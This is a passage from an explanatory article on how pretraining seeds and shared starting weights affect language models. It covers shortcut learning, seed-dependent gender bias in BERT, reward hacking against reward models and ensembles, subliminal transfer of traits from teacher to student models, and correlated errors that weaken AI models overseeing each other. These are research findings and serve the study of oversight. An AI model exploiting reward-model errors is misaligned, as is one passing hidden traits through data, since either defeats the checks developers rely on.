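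Results were fairly stable in five of HANS's six main categories. In the sixth, where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many different solutions that fit the training data about equally well. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that models relying on the shortcut and models that generalise better lie in separate basins of the loss, which are regions of weights where the loss stays low, separated by higher loss. Although the models started from the same pretrained weights, the order of the examples and the random initial weights in the final classifier apparently determined which basin each model ended in.

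D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 BERT models with different pretraining and fine-tuning seeds, so the effects of the two can be compared. The models rated how similar two sentences were in meaning. To measure gender stereotypes, the researchers tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other professions. They then correlated the results with the actual share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although their scores on the standard test ranged only from 0.87 to 0.90.

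Models from different pretraining runs differed systematically. The published F statistic of 9.66 implies that the pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance in this correlation and fine-tuning for about 70%. Two developers who fine-tune the same pretrained model could therefore produce models with quite different stereotypes without noticing the difference on the standard test.

### Reward models and the pretraining seed

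A reward model scores the responses of a language model. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses for which people have said which they prefer. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the model's estimate of the chance that people prefer y₂ to y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)),

where σ converts any number into a probability. Developers can then train the language model to earn high scores. Much like an adversarial attack, this process can find responses that the reward model rates too highly, which is known as reward hacking. If a reward model with another seed overrates the same responses, it is of little use as a check.

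Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained reward models from T5, a family of language models, at three sizes between 220 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size, they pretrained five models from scratch with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times on each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Models from the same pretraining run derive from one parent. Models from different runs are close to independently trained, but the pretraining seed also determined which sample of text each one learned from, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting weights.

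Two reward models can rank responses identically and still give them very different scores, because adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change their ranking. To make scores comparable between models, Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

For every task and model size, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Differences appeared when a reward model was used to choose the best of several responses. Other reward models from the same pretraining run also gave its choices high scores, but those from different runs gave them significantly lower scores. This difference persisted in larger models.

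When two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, their choices differed more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful answers. Random choices would differ 94% of the time, so the two models could still have had much in common.

As a language model was trained with a reward model, reward models disagreed more about how to rank the language model's responses, especially when the reward models came from different pretraining runs. This fits the earlier results on attacks. A search directed at one model increasingly finds inputs that exploit that model's errors, and models from the same pretraining run share more of those errors.

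An ensemble of reward models can correct some of these errors, because a response that exploits one member may get low scores from the others. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they generalised better when their members came from different pretraining runs than when the members differed only in fine-tuning seed. A developer building an ensemble would therefore do better to pretrain each member separately, although this takes far more compute.

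Even ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did not eliminate reward hacking, because all the members overrated the same kinds of response. Language models trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those trained for summary quality wrote ones that were too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answers. The shared errors probably came from the fine-tuning data, which was the same for all members, though the similar pretraining text could also have contributed.

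### What passes between models with the same starting weights

Shared starting weights may also let one model pass traits to another through seemingly unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) on this effect, which they call subliminal learning. They told one language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers, and the student sometimes showed a fondness for cats too. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also appeared in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another group later found it in Gemma-3-4B.

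A short calculation shows why a common starting point could matter. Let θ₀ be the student's starting weights and suppose that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that produces the trait. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, for whatever inputs the training data contain. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

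ηJᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. The product of this step with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change, even if the training data consist only of numbers, unless Δ has no effect on those outputs.

A student with separately drawn starting weights has no such guarantee. It can learn to imitate the numbers, but the weight changes that do this may be unrelated to Δ. Even if they were related, Δ might not produce a fondness for cats when added to different weights. On this account, a derived copy should pick up hidden traits much more easily than a model pretrained with another seed.

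This resembles the difference between seed-specific and shared adversarial perturbations. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues, new networks learned from perturbations that contained patterns found in natural images. A number sequence, however, is unlikely to contain a general sign of liking cats and more likely to carry information that depends on the particular weights that produced it.

The calculation leaves some of the effect unexplained. The teacher in the cat example had a different prompt, not different weights, so the argument applies only if the prompt acts like a small change in the weights. The gradient step also has components in other directions, which could outweigh the trait. As its title indicates, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it keeps the original weights fixed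 and trains a small addition to them. If that is right, shared starting weights are not sufficient for subliminal learning in practice, though they may still be necessary.

### Errors shared by different language models

Language models from different companies also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. With four options per question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree 33% of the time.

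This score complements κ, which measures how often two models fail on the same questions but ignores what they answer. It can also exceed the random level simply because some wrong options are closer to being right than others, and better models tend to choose those. By the rough calculation above, the corresponding figure for the retrained ResNet-50s was 62%, although they had 1,000 classes to choose from.

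Errors were substantially more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. The study concludes that as language models improve, their errors are becoming more alike. A language model may therefore be a poor judge of another's answers, because it can accept a mistake it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises the same concern about using models to oversee one another. Its similarity measure also accounts for correct answers and the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

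Neither study isolates the effect of the seed, because the models also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning. Models from one developer may even start from the same pretrained weights. A proper baseline would be one large language model pretrained several times, changing only the seed. If those copies shared nearly as many errors as models from different companies do, another company's model would be little better as a check than a retrained copy. Of the experiments described here, the five T5 pretraining runs come closest to this baseline, but those models had at most 3 billion parameters, and each run also used a different sample of text.
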